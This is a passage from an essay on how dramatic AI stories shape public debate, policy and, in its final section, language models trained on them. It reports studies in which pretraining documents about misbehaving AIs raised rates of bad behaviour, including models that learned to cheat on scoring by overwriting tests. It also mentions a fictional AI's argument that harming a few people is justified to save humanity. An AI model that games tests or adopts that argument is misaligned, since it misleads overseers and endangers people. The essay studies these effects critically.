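### Do dramatic dangers crowd out ordinary ones?

Some researchers worry more about how vivid dangers affect the whole debate than about particular films. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* warns that exaggerated hopes and fears may misinform public debate, with consequences for research, funding and regulation. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

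In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that such stories also lead governments to consider fewer policies. They compare three texts: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work; a manifesto for faster technological progress by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. In their view, all three make the future look more settled than it is. People who fear extinction call for central control, people who want faster progress reject regulation, and some critics of present harms see reform as useless.

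This argument is about what the texts encourage, and a single text from each camp can't show how any government responded. MIRI's text also fits the argument badly. MIRI asks for an international agreement and an off switch, which it would have no reason to do if it thought disaster was inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that critics of present harms influenced the European Union's AI Act, so dramatic stories evidently didn't prevent that law.

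*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments on whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. The 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms or its benefits. Those about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout.

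This reply is strong when applied to the public but weaker when applied to governments, because a citizen can worry about two problems at once more easily than a small ministry can write two laws at once. It also relies on headlines, which are shorter and less absorbing than films. Still, the claim that dramatic stories crowd out other problems in government now needs evidence from government, such as a bill on biased hiring software that was set aside for one on superintelligence.

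The Budapest interviews suggest that dramatic stories could have the opposite effect, because people who think of machine uprisings as a twenty-third-century problem have little reason to demand action now. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Andreessen's manifesto similarly associates caution about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator. Being told that a risk is "just science fiction" may mislead a government as much as being told "we saw the movie".

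The Royal Society recommends adding stories with a wider range of authors and main characters, and being open about uncertainty. It considers it neither possible nor desirable to control which stories people tell. Vicsek and Pinter suggest an exercise called backcasting, in which people agree on a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. This could have helped the students who imagined nothing beyond a robot that does the dishes.

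### Stories as training data

AI models also learn from stories. A language model first learns to predict an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and developers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The collection includes novels, plot summaries and arguments about dangerous AI, so a model that is told it is an AI might draw on what it has read about how AIs behave. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a model could go wrong because stories about AIs rebelling shaped its expectations about itself. He presents this as a possibility, not as something his company has measured.

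Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training similar models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Adding artificial documents about badly behaved AIs made a model choose bad behaviour more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of bad choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Further training as an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

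This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the research on human audiences, because the researchers controlled all of the models' training data. But the documents they added were written for the experiment, not existing works such as *Colossus* or *The Terminator*, and the models were small by present standards. The results show that writing about AI can influence a model's behaviour, but not how much fiction influences large commercial models.

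An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), tested a narrower habit, cheating on scoring. Researchers trained a model on artificial documents that discussed AIs cheating in this way but did not demonstrate it. The model became more likely to cheat. Further training with developers' usual methods removed the most serious forms of cheating, such as overwriting the tests.

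The stories of VIKI and Calvin contain an argument that harming a few people is justified if it saves humanity, and it is more persuasive than anything Skynet says. The better stories also contain the objections. Neither experiment compared stories about protective AI with stories about plainly hostile AI, so it isn't known whether a model trained on the protective kind is more likely to adopt the argument or to recognise what is wrong with it.
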